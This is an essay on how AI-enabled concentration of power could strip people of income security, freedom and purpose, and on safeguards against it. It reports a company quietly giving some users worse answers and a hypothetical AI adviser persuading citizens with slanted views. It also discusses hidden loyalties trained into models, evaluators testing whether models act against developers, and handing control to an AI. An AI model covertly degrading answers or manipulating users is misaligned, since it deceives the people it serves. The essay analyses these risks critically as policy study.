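Ana wants to publish an article against a plan to flood a valley for a power station, and publishing it is worth about $1,000 to her. She will receive $1.44 million in payments over the next 40 years. Under the council, she thinks the article has a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing her all of that money, so her expected loss is $1,440 and she doesn't publish. If the courts reduce that chance to 1 in 100,000, her expected loss is about $14 and she publishes.

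The council may never have stopped anyone's payment, and it would seldom have a reason to with citizens like Ana. But in Pettit's terms, attaching a penalty to an option replaces it with a worse one, so Ana can no longer write the article without risking her income.

The gift also limits what she can plan. A bank might lend her the money for a boatbuilding workshop if a court would enforce her right to the income for decades, but it would be unlikely to if the payments could stop next month. So the same income could leave her with fewer worthwhile things to do if it came as a gift.

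A written right depends on the rulers' goodwill if nobody can enforce it. The 1936 Soviet constitution guaranteed freedom of speech and of the press, but no court would have upheld either against Stalin. In an automated oligarchy, a law promising everyone an income would offer no more protection if the rulers could ignore the judges.

Japan's samurai still depended on hereditary stipends after their skills became obsolete. Carvalho mentions them because conscripted peasants with modern rifles could defeat the most skilled swordsmen in the world. Japan's new government began conscripting commoners in 1873, and in 1876 it forced the samurai to exchange their stipends for bonds, which gave many of them much less to live on. Some rebelled the next year, and the conscript army crushed them. Many others found new careers as officials, teachers and police officers, but only because the new state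 needed educated people.

Democracies cut payments too. Alaska gives nearly every resident a yearly share of the earnings from its oil fund. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividends, and the state's highest court ruled that residents had no enforceable claim to it. The veto helped make Walker unpopular, and he dropped his re-election campaign in 2018. Voters then elected a candidate who had promised full dividends. Residents didn't reliably get full dividends, but politicians have had to argue about the issue at every election since.

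### How rulers could narrow people's aims

Rulers who never touched anyone's income could still limit what people did with their lives. Ambitious projects would probably need the best AI. A father who wants to find a treatment for his daughter's rare disease could do little with a chatbot that refuses most questions about biology. In the fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, only people with connections to the ruling council or the big AI companies get the most advanced tools, while most citizens use limited consumer versions. Carvalho adds that rulers could deny AI to anyone they disliked, or secretly give them a worse version. The father would find it hard to prove that anyone had tampered with his AI, and he might conclude that he wasn't clever enough. Rulers who owned most of the land, laboratories and concert halls could ration those too.

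AI advisers could influence what people want. In the same scenario, citizens ask their personal AI, made by one of the two dominant AI companies, about a merger between those companies, and it persuades them that the merger serves the national interest. 80,000 Hours points out that careless training could produce this kind of bias unintentionally. An 18-year-old who asks what to do with her life could get equally slanted advice. The rulers would not need to ban investigative journalism if AI advisers suggested it slightly less often than joining a choir.

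Some careers, such as judge, ambassador or newspaper editor, would probably stay in human hands because people want a person in charge. These would be among the few ways left to do something that mattered to strangers, and rulers could keep them for relatives and friends. Rulers could also decide who counted as an artist or a scholar. In 1964, a Soviet judge asked the poet Joseph Brodsky, a future Nobel laureate, who had enrolled him in the ranks of poets. The court then convicted him of "social parasitism" for not having a proper job.

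Social rank could become fixed even if nobody planned it. When income comes from ownership or a ruler's grant, parents can pass both their income and their rank to their children unless someone taxes the income or a newcomer overtakes them. Wars, inventions and elections have upset old hierarchies, but rulers without rivals would face few such upheavals. A child whose family receives the lowest payments might become a brilliant pianist and still be unable to raise her family's rank.

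The largest loss may be most people's say in decisions about the long-term future, such as whether to settle other planets or redesign the human body. 80,000 Hours worries that a small group would impose its current moral views without questioning them, and asks readers to imagine that the Romans' moral blind spots had become permanent policy. Slavery was one of them, and people with no official power helped correct it. In 1792, about 390,000 people in Britain signed petitions against the slave trade, though most could not vote, and Parliament abolished the trade in 1807. Oligarchs might answer such a question correctly by themselves, but other people would have contributed nothing to the answer.

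### The comparison with colonised peoples

Carvalho thinks earlier waves of automation may be a poor guide to AI, and that the closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. Colonial governments confiscated land, took children from their families and attacked religious rituals, hunting, fishing and traditional political institutions. With fewer adults to learn from, people found it hard to join the new economy or to keep up their old ways of life, and addiction and other social problems followed.

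He expects AI to damage human abilities in a similar way, through a feedback loop, so AI could overtake people partly because their skills decline. A student who hears that AI now beats 85% of competitive programmers is less likely to learn to code, so the next generation of programmers will be weaker and the same AI will beat more of them. Skills also support one another. An economist who has never constructed a proof may struggle to think of new theories. Young people pick up patience and punctuality from working adults nearby, and in a neighbourhood where nobody works, they have fewer examples to copy.

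The comparison with indigenous peoples combines the two kinds of loss. Automation causes the decline in skills and role models, which could happen even in a democracy that paid everyone generously. Confiscating land and taking children were acts of power that automation does not require. Conquest and disease also killed enormous numbers of indigenous people, so it is hard to attribute the survivors' damaged sense of purpose to any one cause.

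Research in Canada gives some evidence that power matters separately. *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (1998), by the psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde, compared nearly 200 indigenous communities in British Columbia on six signs of control over their own affairs, including self-government, land claims and community-run schools and health services. Communities with all six had no youth suicides during the study, while those with none had the highest rate. Healthier communities may have found it easier to win self-government, and suicides in small populations vary a lot by chance. But the pattern fits the idea that people cope better with losing an old way of life if they control what replaces it.

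### Provided for but without a say

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a similar life of comfortable dependence, but on an AI rather than an oligarchy. It opens with someone building AI at a big lab who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently, and thought this much better than everyone dying. Supporters call this outcome handover. Teslo objects that people would become "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer chose. She also finds few satisfying answers to the question of how people would remain useful to one another.

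It is unclear how many people want this. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and says the general public strongly dislikes the idea. Amodei has denied that he or Anthropic supports handover, but Williams thinks Amodei's writing implies otherwise.

Handing control to an AI would also require an oligarchy, at least briefly. The writer Scott Alexander, as Teslo reads him, favours a version in which people first become convinced that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Someone has to make that request, and if the AI does what its controllers intend, whoever makes it is making the most important decision in history on behalf of everyone else.

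Afterwards, ordinary people would have as little say as they would under human oligarchs. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Being Against Handoverism* that, apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative he has heard is either worse or too unstable to last. Teslo's objection could be right even if Mowshowitz is correct, since being unable to avoid a loss does not make it smaller.

### Play and games

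The best case for optimism is that people might flourish without being needed. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, supposes that humanity develops superintelligence safely and governs it well, and asks what people would then do all day. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that most earlier utopias still have problems and just handle them better, whereas Bostrom imagines a world with no practical need for any human effort. *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) notes that AI could do better than people even at enriching their own lives. According to The Independent, Bostrom thinks parents might slightly harm their children by raising them themselves when a machine could do it better.

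He offers five defences against pointlessness: pleasure, richer experiences, activities worth doing for their own sake, artificial purpose and sociocultural entanglement. Climbing Everest is an artificial purpose, since nobody needs to do it. Entanglement covers things that only a particular person can do, such as making a gift by hand for someone they love.

The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that people should welcome the end of work and devote themselves to games. He uses Bernard Suits's definition of a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. Games give people skills to master and standards to meet, and it doesn't matter that a machine could do better.

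Chess supports Danaher's view. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and 25 years later Chess.com had 100 million registered members. Many of them rarely play, but chess has clearly not died out.

In *We Won't "Just Hang Out"*, Borretti (2026) doubts that a life of leisure would work. As a teenager, he made friends by asking strangers in chatrooms for help installing Linux. Today he would ask Claude, the AI model, and meet nobody. Work and university also bring people together, and he expects both to become pointless. Endless AI entertainment would compete with friends for people's time, and people who had never struggled with anything might have little to say to one another.

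Borretti seems right that automation threatens groups that formed because people needed help. But chess players want a human opponent, and members of choirs, football teams and book clubs also want to do these things with other people. Communities like these can survive automation, though some people would need a push to join one. Most of what Borretti fears would also threaten an automated democracy, so it is not specific to oligarchy.

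The prospect of a life of play is much less reassuring if power is concentrated. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* assumes good government, so it describes something like the automated democracy and gives no reason to expect the same life under an oligarchy. Rulers could easily supply pleasure, and they would have little reason to interfere with games such as golf. But Danaher also wants people to be free to choose among many ways of living and to move between them, and somebody has to guarantee that freedom. If a few people owned the virtual worlds, the stadiums and the land, they would control who could enter, and players would have nobody to appeal to if the owners closed a game or expelled them.

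### Family, faith and craft under autocracy

People have lived meaningful lives under all kinds of dictators. They fell in love, raised children, prayed and became skilled carpenters, so any theory implying that their lives were pointless would be wrong.

Some even pursued a calling in the parts of life that the state left alone. The anthropologist Alexei Yurchak, in *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2005), describes people in the late Soviet Union who took undemanding jobs, such as tending boilers, so that they had time for music, philosophy or history. They had little interest in either supporting or opposing the government. An automated oligarchy might give everyone even more free time, without requiring them to have a job.

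How much freedom people had still depended heavily on their rulers. In communist Poland, the Catholic Church lost most of its schools but kept its priests, its seminaries, a university in Lublin and a large following. Communist Albania banned all religion in 1967 and closed every church and mosque. Poland's rulers, who were not necessarily kinder, had failed to break the Church and needed the cooperation of workers who belonged to it. A government with automated factories and police would not need their cooperation.

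Family life is harder to control, but rulers have tried. Romania's government banned most abortions in 1966 because it wanted a larger population. The number of births nearly doubled the following year, and many women had children they had not planned. Rulers who no longer needed workers might want fewer people instead.

These examples show that autocracy doesn't always destroy purpose, and that private life can supply much of it. They are weaker evidence about an automated oligarchy, because Soviet and Polish workers also got purpose from being needed. Even miners who despised the government knew that people needed their coal to stay warm.

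### Would secure rulers be kind?

Dictators censor and torture partly because they fear losing power. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that rulers who were certain to stay in power forever would have no rational reason to do either, and might let people say whatever they liked. The people who took power might also be unusually competent, or might have taken it reluctantly to stop a dangerous race between AI developers.

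This argument is better than it looks, because much of the misery in autocracies comes from rulers' insecurity. But rulers would have to get through a dangerous period before they felt secure, and they might do most of the killing then. They might also never feel secure, since each oligarch could still fear the others. Stalin had defeated his main rivals by 1930, yet the police executed about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938. He may have believed he was in danger, and other people cannot decide when a ruler should feel safe.

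Rulers who are safe from revolt also lose a reason to help people, since fear of revolt is probably part of why Gulf monarchs spent so much on welfare. 80,000 Hours expects that people willing to seize power will quite often have other bad traits, and points out that spite and fanaticism don't depend on fear. The fanatical Khmer Rouge, for example, killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979.

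Suppose the rulers are kind, and they pay everyone well, permit every religion and never censor a newspaper. People would have almost as much income as in an automated democracy, and perhaps almost as much variety. But they would have no say in how they were governed, and Ana would still have to wonder what the next ruler would be like. Pettit would call her unfree because she depends on the rulers' goodwill. Someone who finds his theory too demanding could reasonably think that Ana was doing fine, and might prefer her life to that of a free person in a poor and violent country. The case against benevolent oligarchy is therefore strongest when a similarly rich democracy is possible. Even when it isn't, nobody could replace the rulers if they stopped being kind.

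### If the rulers never leave

Most autocracies have ended within a few decades, often because a dictator died, lost a war or lost the army's support. An AI-enabled oligarchy might avoid all three. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI systems running a government could preserve a dead ruler's values indefinitely, and that a single power ruling the whole world would have no foreign enemies.

A small change in a regime's yearly chance of ending makes a large difference to the people living under it. If the chance is the same every year, the average number of years until the regime ends is one divided by that chance.

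| Chance that the regime ends in a given year | Average wait | Chance that it ends within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 92% |
| 1% | 100 years | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 5% |

If a regime has a 5% chance of falling each year, a 20-year-old will probably live to see it fall, so she has a reason to learn its history, teach her children a banned language, or write a book and hide it. The playwright Václav Havel went to prison in Czechoslovakia in 1979 and was president by the end of 1989. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the same efforts would very probably come to nothing in her lifetime. Some people would make them anyway, but a nearly permanent regime would take away a kind of purpose that people still have under ordinary dictators.

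Predictions of everlasting rule have a poor record. The Nazis' "thousand-year Reich" lasted twelve years. No AI has ever preserved anyone's values for even a decade, and instructions that seem clear today could become ambiguous in circumstances their author never imagined. The oligarchs' heirs might also resent living under a dead founder's orders. A permanent oligarchy is therefore far from certain, but even one that lasted 300 years would rule almost everyone born in its first two centuries for their whole lives.

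A kind founder could use permanence to protect people by instructing the AI to pay everyone forever and to refuse any later order to stop, even from the founder. Ana's income would then be safer than in most democracies, and nobody could use it to silence her, but nobody could improve the terms either. Teslo has a similar worry, according to EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026), that a permanent transfer of authority could stop later generations from making their own choices. If people in 2200 came to see one of the founder's rules as we now see slavery, they could collect 390,000 signatures against it, but nobody would have the power to change it.

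## What could keep power and purpose widely shared?

Most safeguards against an AI-enabled oligarchy have to exist before it forms, because rulers nobody can remove could repeal them. People have proposed many, and some come from company leaders who would probably belong to such an oligarchy. Each would block a particular route to power, so a measure that protects people's incomes may not affect who controls the AI.

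### Sharing the profits

A public wealth fund owns shares on behalf of a whole population, so people without wages still get part of the profits. In the earlier example where capital grew a hundredfold and workers' share of income fell to 13%, a fund that owned 15% of all capital would have earned as much as all the workers combined.

Norway's fund shows roughly how much capital this takes. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year, roughly its expected long-run return. The fund holds $300,000 per citizen, so that comes to $9,000 each a year. To pay everyone $3,000 a month at that rate, a fund would need $1.2 million per person, or about $408 trillion for the 340 million people in the United States. That is slightly more than Davidson's estimate of all the world's productive physical capital. So a fund could replace wages only in a much richer economy, and the government would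 have to buy its shares before expectations of that growth raised their price.

Alaska protects its Permanent Fund better than it protects the dividend paid to residents. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 so that at least a quarter of mineral royalties go into the fund, and politicians can't spend that capital without another public vote. But the dividend depends on ordinary law and the yearly budget, so a governor could halve it in 2016.

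A large fund could also make an oligarchy easier to form if a head of government controlled its shareholder votes. In August 2025, the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The public got a share in any profits, but the deal tied the president and the company together without adding a check on either.

Giving shares to individuals would avoid this. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman proposed that large companies pay 2.5% of their value each year in shares, to be distributed to every adult. After 28 years, the original owners would hold less than half of such a company. No country has tried this, but Russia did something similar when it privatised state industry in 1992. Every citizen could get a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a few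 years a small group of businessmen owned much of the country's industry, partly through later insider deals. A ban on selling would have prevented some of this, but it would also have stopped families from selling their shares in an emergency.

Governments could instead tax computing power, which is easier to measure than profit because chips are easy to count and few companies make the advanced ones. At 50 cents per chip per hour, a data centre with 100,000 chips would owe $438 million a year. But a cancer laboratory would pay the same rate as a company trying to dominate its market, and data centres could move abroad. In 2025, Dario Amodei suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue. No large economy has adopted either tax.

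These measures would shift control only if the public's shares carried enough votes, but the shares Anthropic sold to the public do not.

### Loosening the companies' hold on the market

Competition policy tries to stop one company from becoming a supplier nobody can do without. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that this has to start with the markets AI depends on. Models learn from web data, run on cloud companies' computers and reach people through search engines, browsers and app stores. The United States never passed laws suited to the few companies that run those markets. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency, which could, for example, forbid a cloud company to charge rival AI developers more than it charges its own developers.

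The main objection is that competition law is slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge decided on remedies in September 2025. Long before a case like that ended, a company whose capabilities were doubling every few months could be too far ahead for rivals to catch.

Open-weight models are a much faster way to share power. They already exist, are only months behind the best closed models, and have the support of many researchers and smaller companies. A developer can't cut off someone who has already downloaded one. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that open models may not be enough, because the best closed models may stay ahead and people need capital to make much use of an open one. A village school and a hedge fund can download the same model,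 but the hedge fund can afford to run far more copies. Open models also carry a safety risk, because a developer can't take back one that turns out to be dangerous.

Public computing would help with the shortage of capital. Konwinski thinks his proposed research centre might even benefit from having fewer resources than the companies, because scarcity could push it towards ideas they overlook. Some public computing already exists, such as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 has roughly 200 times as much computing power.

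Vincent and colleagues would rather give bargaining power to the people whose writing, research and records train the models. Suppose an AI developer wants patient records from 100 hospitals. The full set is worth $100 million to the developer, but the records are so similar that those from any 99 hospitals are worth $99.9 million. A hospital negotiating alone can ask for no more than the $100,000 its own records add, so the hospitals get at most $10 million in total. If they negotiate together, they can ask for up to $100 million. They could also demand a say in what the developer does with the data.

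Competition law may treat such a group as a cartel, so the proposal asks governments to declare that it isn't one. The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 is a partial precedent, since it won limits on how studios could use AI. But the writers could stop production, while data is harder to withhold once it is public, as mathematicians found. Collective bargaining would probably work best for information that AI companies can't generate or copy, such as new medical records, and bargaining needs to start before the companies have enough of it.

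### AI that refuses

Automation removes the officials and soldiers who might refuse an illegal order, so one response is to train AI to refuse as well. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, forbids Claude to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. Anthropic reasons that such seizures have needed "many hands", and that AI workers should be as capable of refusing as human ones. To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process such as an election, whether courts and the press can still check them, and whether they are acting openly. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, rules out using its models for mass surveillance or to undermine people's participation in civic life.

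If models can be trained to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, this is one of the easiest safeguards to apply, since a single rule covers every copy of a model. But whoever trains a model can train another one without the rule, and Anthropic's constitution does not cover all of its specialised models. The rule also leaves a private company to define legitimacy, so its models might refuse to help an elected government carry out radical but lawful plans.

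In 2025, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a less contentious standard, under which AI agents should refuse to break the law even when an official tells them to. Legislators write the law, so the company would no longer be choosing the rules. But nobody may know what the law requires until after the agent has acted. When President Nixon had the Watergate prosecutor dismissed, the official who carried out the order believed that it was legal. A federal court ruled 25 days later that it wasn't. An AI in his position would have had to predict that ruling. The standard also wouldn't help against a leader who changed the law first.

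Whistleblower protection relies on people instead. In the earlier example, ten conspirators who each had a 2% chance of giving the plot away kept it secret 82% of the time. If legal protection raised each person's chance of reporting it to 20%, they would keep it secret only 11% of the time. California has protected some AI company employees since January 2026, but its law defines catastrophic risk mainly by deaths and property damage. It may not clearly cover someone who reports that an executive has given a model a secret loyalty. Whistleblower protection also becomes less effective as AI replaces the staff who would report a plot.

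### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with much the same access as employees, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Six people from METR had begun work there by mid-October. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it shows the evidence to outsiders who publish their conclusions. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto METR's reports but can require some redactions.

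OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. Under the Apollo terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. The evaluators can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can prove it another way, though they may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz is glad that the agreements exist but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised.

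In September, both companies endorsed editorial independence for evaluators, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) later reported that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It also reported that one idea under discussion was to have company staff watch the evaluators work. Protecting trade secrets is a real concern, but some of the same information shows how risky a model is.

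Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. Some of METR's staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and the organisation shares a building with some of them. Anthropic can also withdraw whatever authority it grants, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors. A few days before the pledge became public, Anthropic declined to let a British safety institute test its latest model, which showed that such oversight was voluntary, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries instead that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI would try to seize control. Until there are, an evaluator's verdict is worth much less than evidence that other researchers can examine.

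Apollo's four questions at OpenAI have a more basic limitation as a safeguard against oligarchy, because they all concern whether a model would work against its developer. A model that passed every test would be perfectly obedient, which is what an executive planning to seize power would want. Evaluators would also have to check who can use the least restricted models, what those people ask for, and whether anyone has trained in a hidden loyalty. Evaluators who already work on site with access to training records are well placed to do this. They would need a mandate that covers the company's leaders as well as its models, and preferably a law that stops the leaders from ending it.

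### When safety concentrates control

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and host evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

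David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term usually describes a regulator that serves the industry it is supposed to control. In September, Sacks had answered Amodei's first call for a slowdown by asking why companies needed permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) favours regulation but was also suspicious, because Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public.

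Sacks's charge is plausible for some parts of the plan. If audits and paperwork cost $50 million a year, they take 0.1% of a company's revenue if it brings in $50 billion, but half if it brings in $100 million. Legislators can fix this by exempting small developers. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. If only the leader had to wait 90 days, the best open-weight model, which was 93 days behind in early December, could almost catch up. But if every American developer had to wait, the leader would stay ahead of the others.

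A slowdown can also weaken competition even when no regulator is involved. Companies that agree to go slower risk breaking competition law, and Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, notes that Congress had already written the antitrust bill the companies wanted. If rivals may legally meet to decide how fast to develop their products, they might also make other agreements that reduce competition.

The power to block training is the riskier part of the plan, unless courts can review how officials use it. The June export order showed how much pressure a president can put on a developer with a single letter. A law that let the White House stop any training run would make that pressure permanent, and a president could threaten to block training at a company that refused to help with surveillance. An independent agency with published criteria would be safer. None of this is law yet. Stanton (2026)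 reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats could take up the issue in January, but the White House may not be receptive.

Konwinski objects to centralising AI even when the people in charge mean well. He objected to Anthropic's policy of quietly giving some users worse answers on the grounds that the company assumed the decision was its own to make. He also thinks secrecy makes AI less safe, arguing that medicine and aviation improved because many people could find and correct mistakes. He says the internet stayed open because particular people chose open protocols when incumbents would have preferred closed ones.

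The comparison with aviation works for mistakes that people survive and can study, but less well for an engineered virus, where the first mistake might kill millions. However, misuse depends mostly on how many people have access, while domination depends on how many independent organisations do. The table is based on an assumed one-in-a-million chance per year that each person with access causes a disaster.

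| Who has the model | Independent organisations | People with access | Yearly chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Ten organisations | 10 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| The public | Very many | 1,000,000 | 63% |

If ten organisations with 100 vetted users each had the best AI, misuse would be no more likely than if one company with 1,000 had it, and no leader would have sole access. The organisations might include universities, courts, a legislature's research staff and allied governments. However, theft would be more likely with ten targets. If each organisation had a 2% yearly chance of losing the model to a spy, the chance that at least one did would be 18%. Keeping the model in the developer's data centre would reduce that risk, but the developer could then cut the others off, so they would need a legal right to access. If all ten organisations were under one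 government, they would also give little protection against that government.

### Keeping people useful

Spreading power would not by itself give people anything to do. A job guarantee offers paid work to anyone who wants it, as the trial in Marienthal did. From 2006, India ran a far larger scheme that entitled rural households to 100 days of paid manual work a year, much of it on roads, ponds and irrigation that villages needed. In an automated economy, it would be hard to find work that machines couldn't do much faster.

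Developers could also build AI to assist workers instead of replacing them. The economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents whose software suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and beginners improved the most because the software had learned from the best agents' conversations. The same conversations could eventually train a system that needs no agents. American taxes encourage employers to replace workers. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that these taxes took about 25% of income from labour but only about 5% of the return on software and equipment. Equalising the rates would remove a reason to automate, but it would not protect a job that AI could do for a hundredth of the wage.

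Citizens' assemblies would give people a part in government. Ireland chose 99 people at random to consider its abortion law, among other subjects, and in 2018 voters approved the change the assembly had recommended. But assemblies usually only advise. France's climate convention made 149 proposals in 2020, and the government weakened or dropped many of them. Assemblies also involve few people. Ireland would need about 670 assemblies of 100 people every year to give each of its roughly four million adults one turn in 60 years. That might be possible if schools, hospitals and towns all held them.

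### Does a reserved role count as contribution?

New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949. In a 2022 poll, nearly three-quarters of the state's residents said they preferred to have someone else do it. The law looks like a way to preserve jobs, since other Americans manage well without attendants, but the attendants also do something that people value.

So a role is a contribution if someone besides its holder would lose something if it disappeared, whatever the reason it exists. A father may let his daughter help with dinner entirely for her benefit and still miss her help when she leaves home. An official whose ministry would run equally well without him contributes nothing, even if the government created his post with great care. If the government has to hide from people that their roles fail this test, as it would if it paid them to write reports that nobody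 read, their sense of purpose rests on a deception, much like that of Taylor's contented Sisyphus.

Some reserved roles pass this test easily because they keep power in check. A defendant gains from being judged by 12 people whom the government didn't choose and can't reprogram, even if a machine would be faster. Human officers who must approve each arrest and election officials who must sign the result offer similar protection. Other people need these roles filled by someone who can refuse, however capable AI becomes. There would be too few of these jobs to employ everyone, and they would mean little if the people in them only approved what a machine proposed. An officer who reviews 500 arrests in an eight-hour day has about 58 seconds for each, so a law that reserved the job for a person would also have to limit the caseload.
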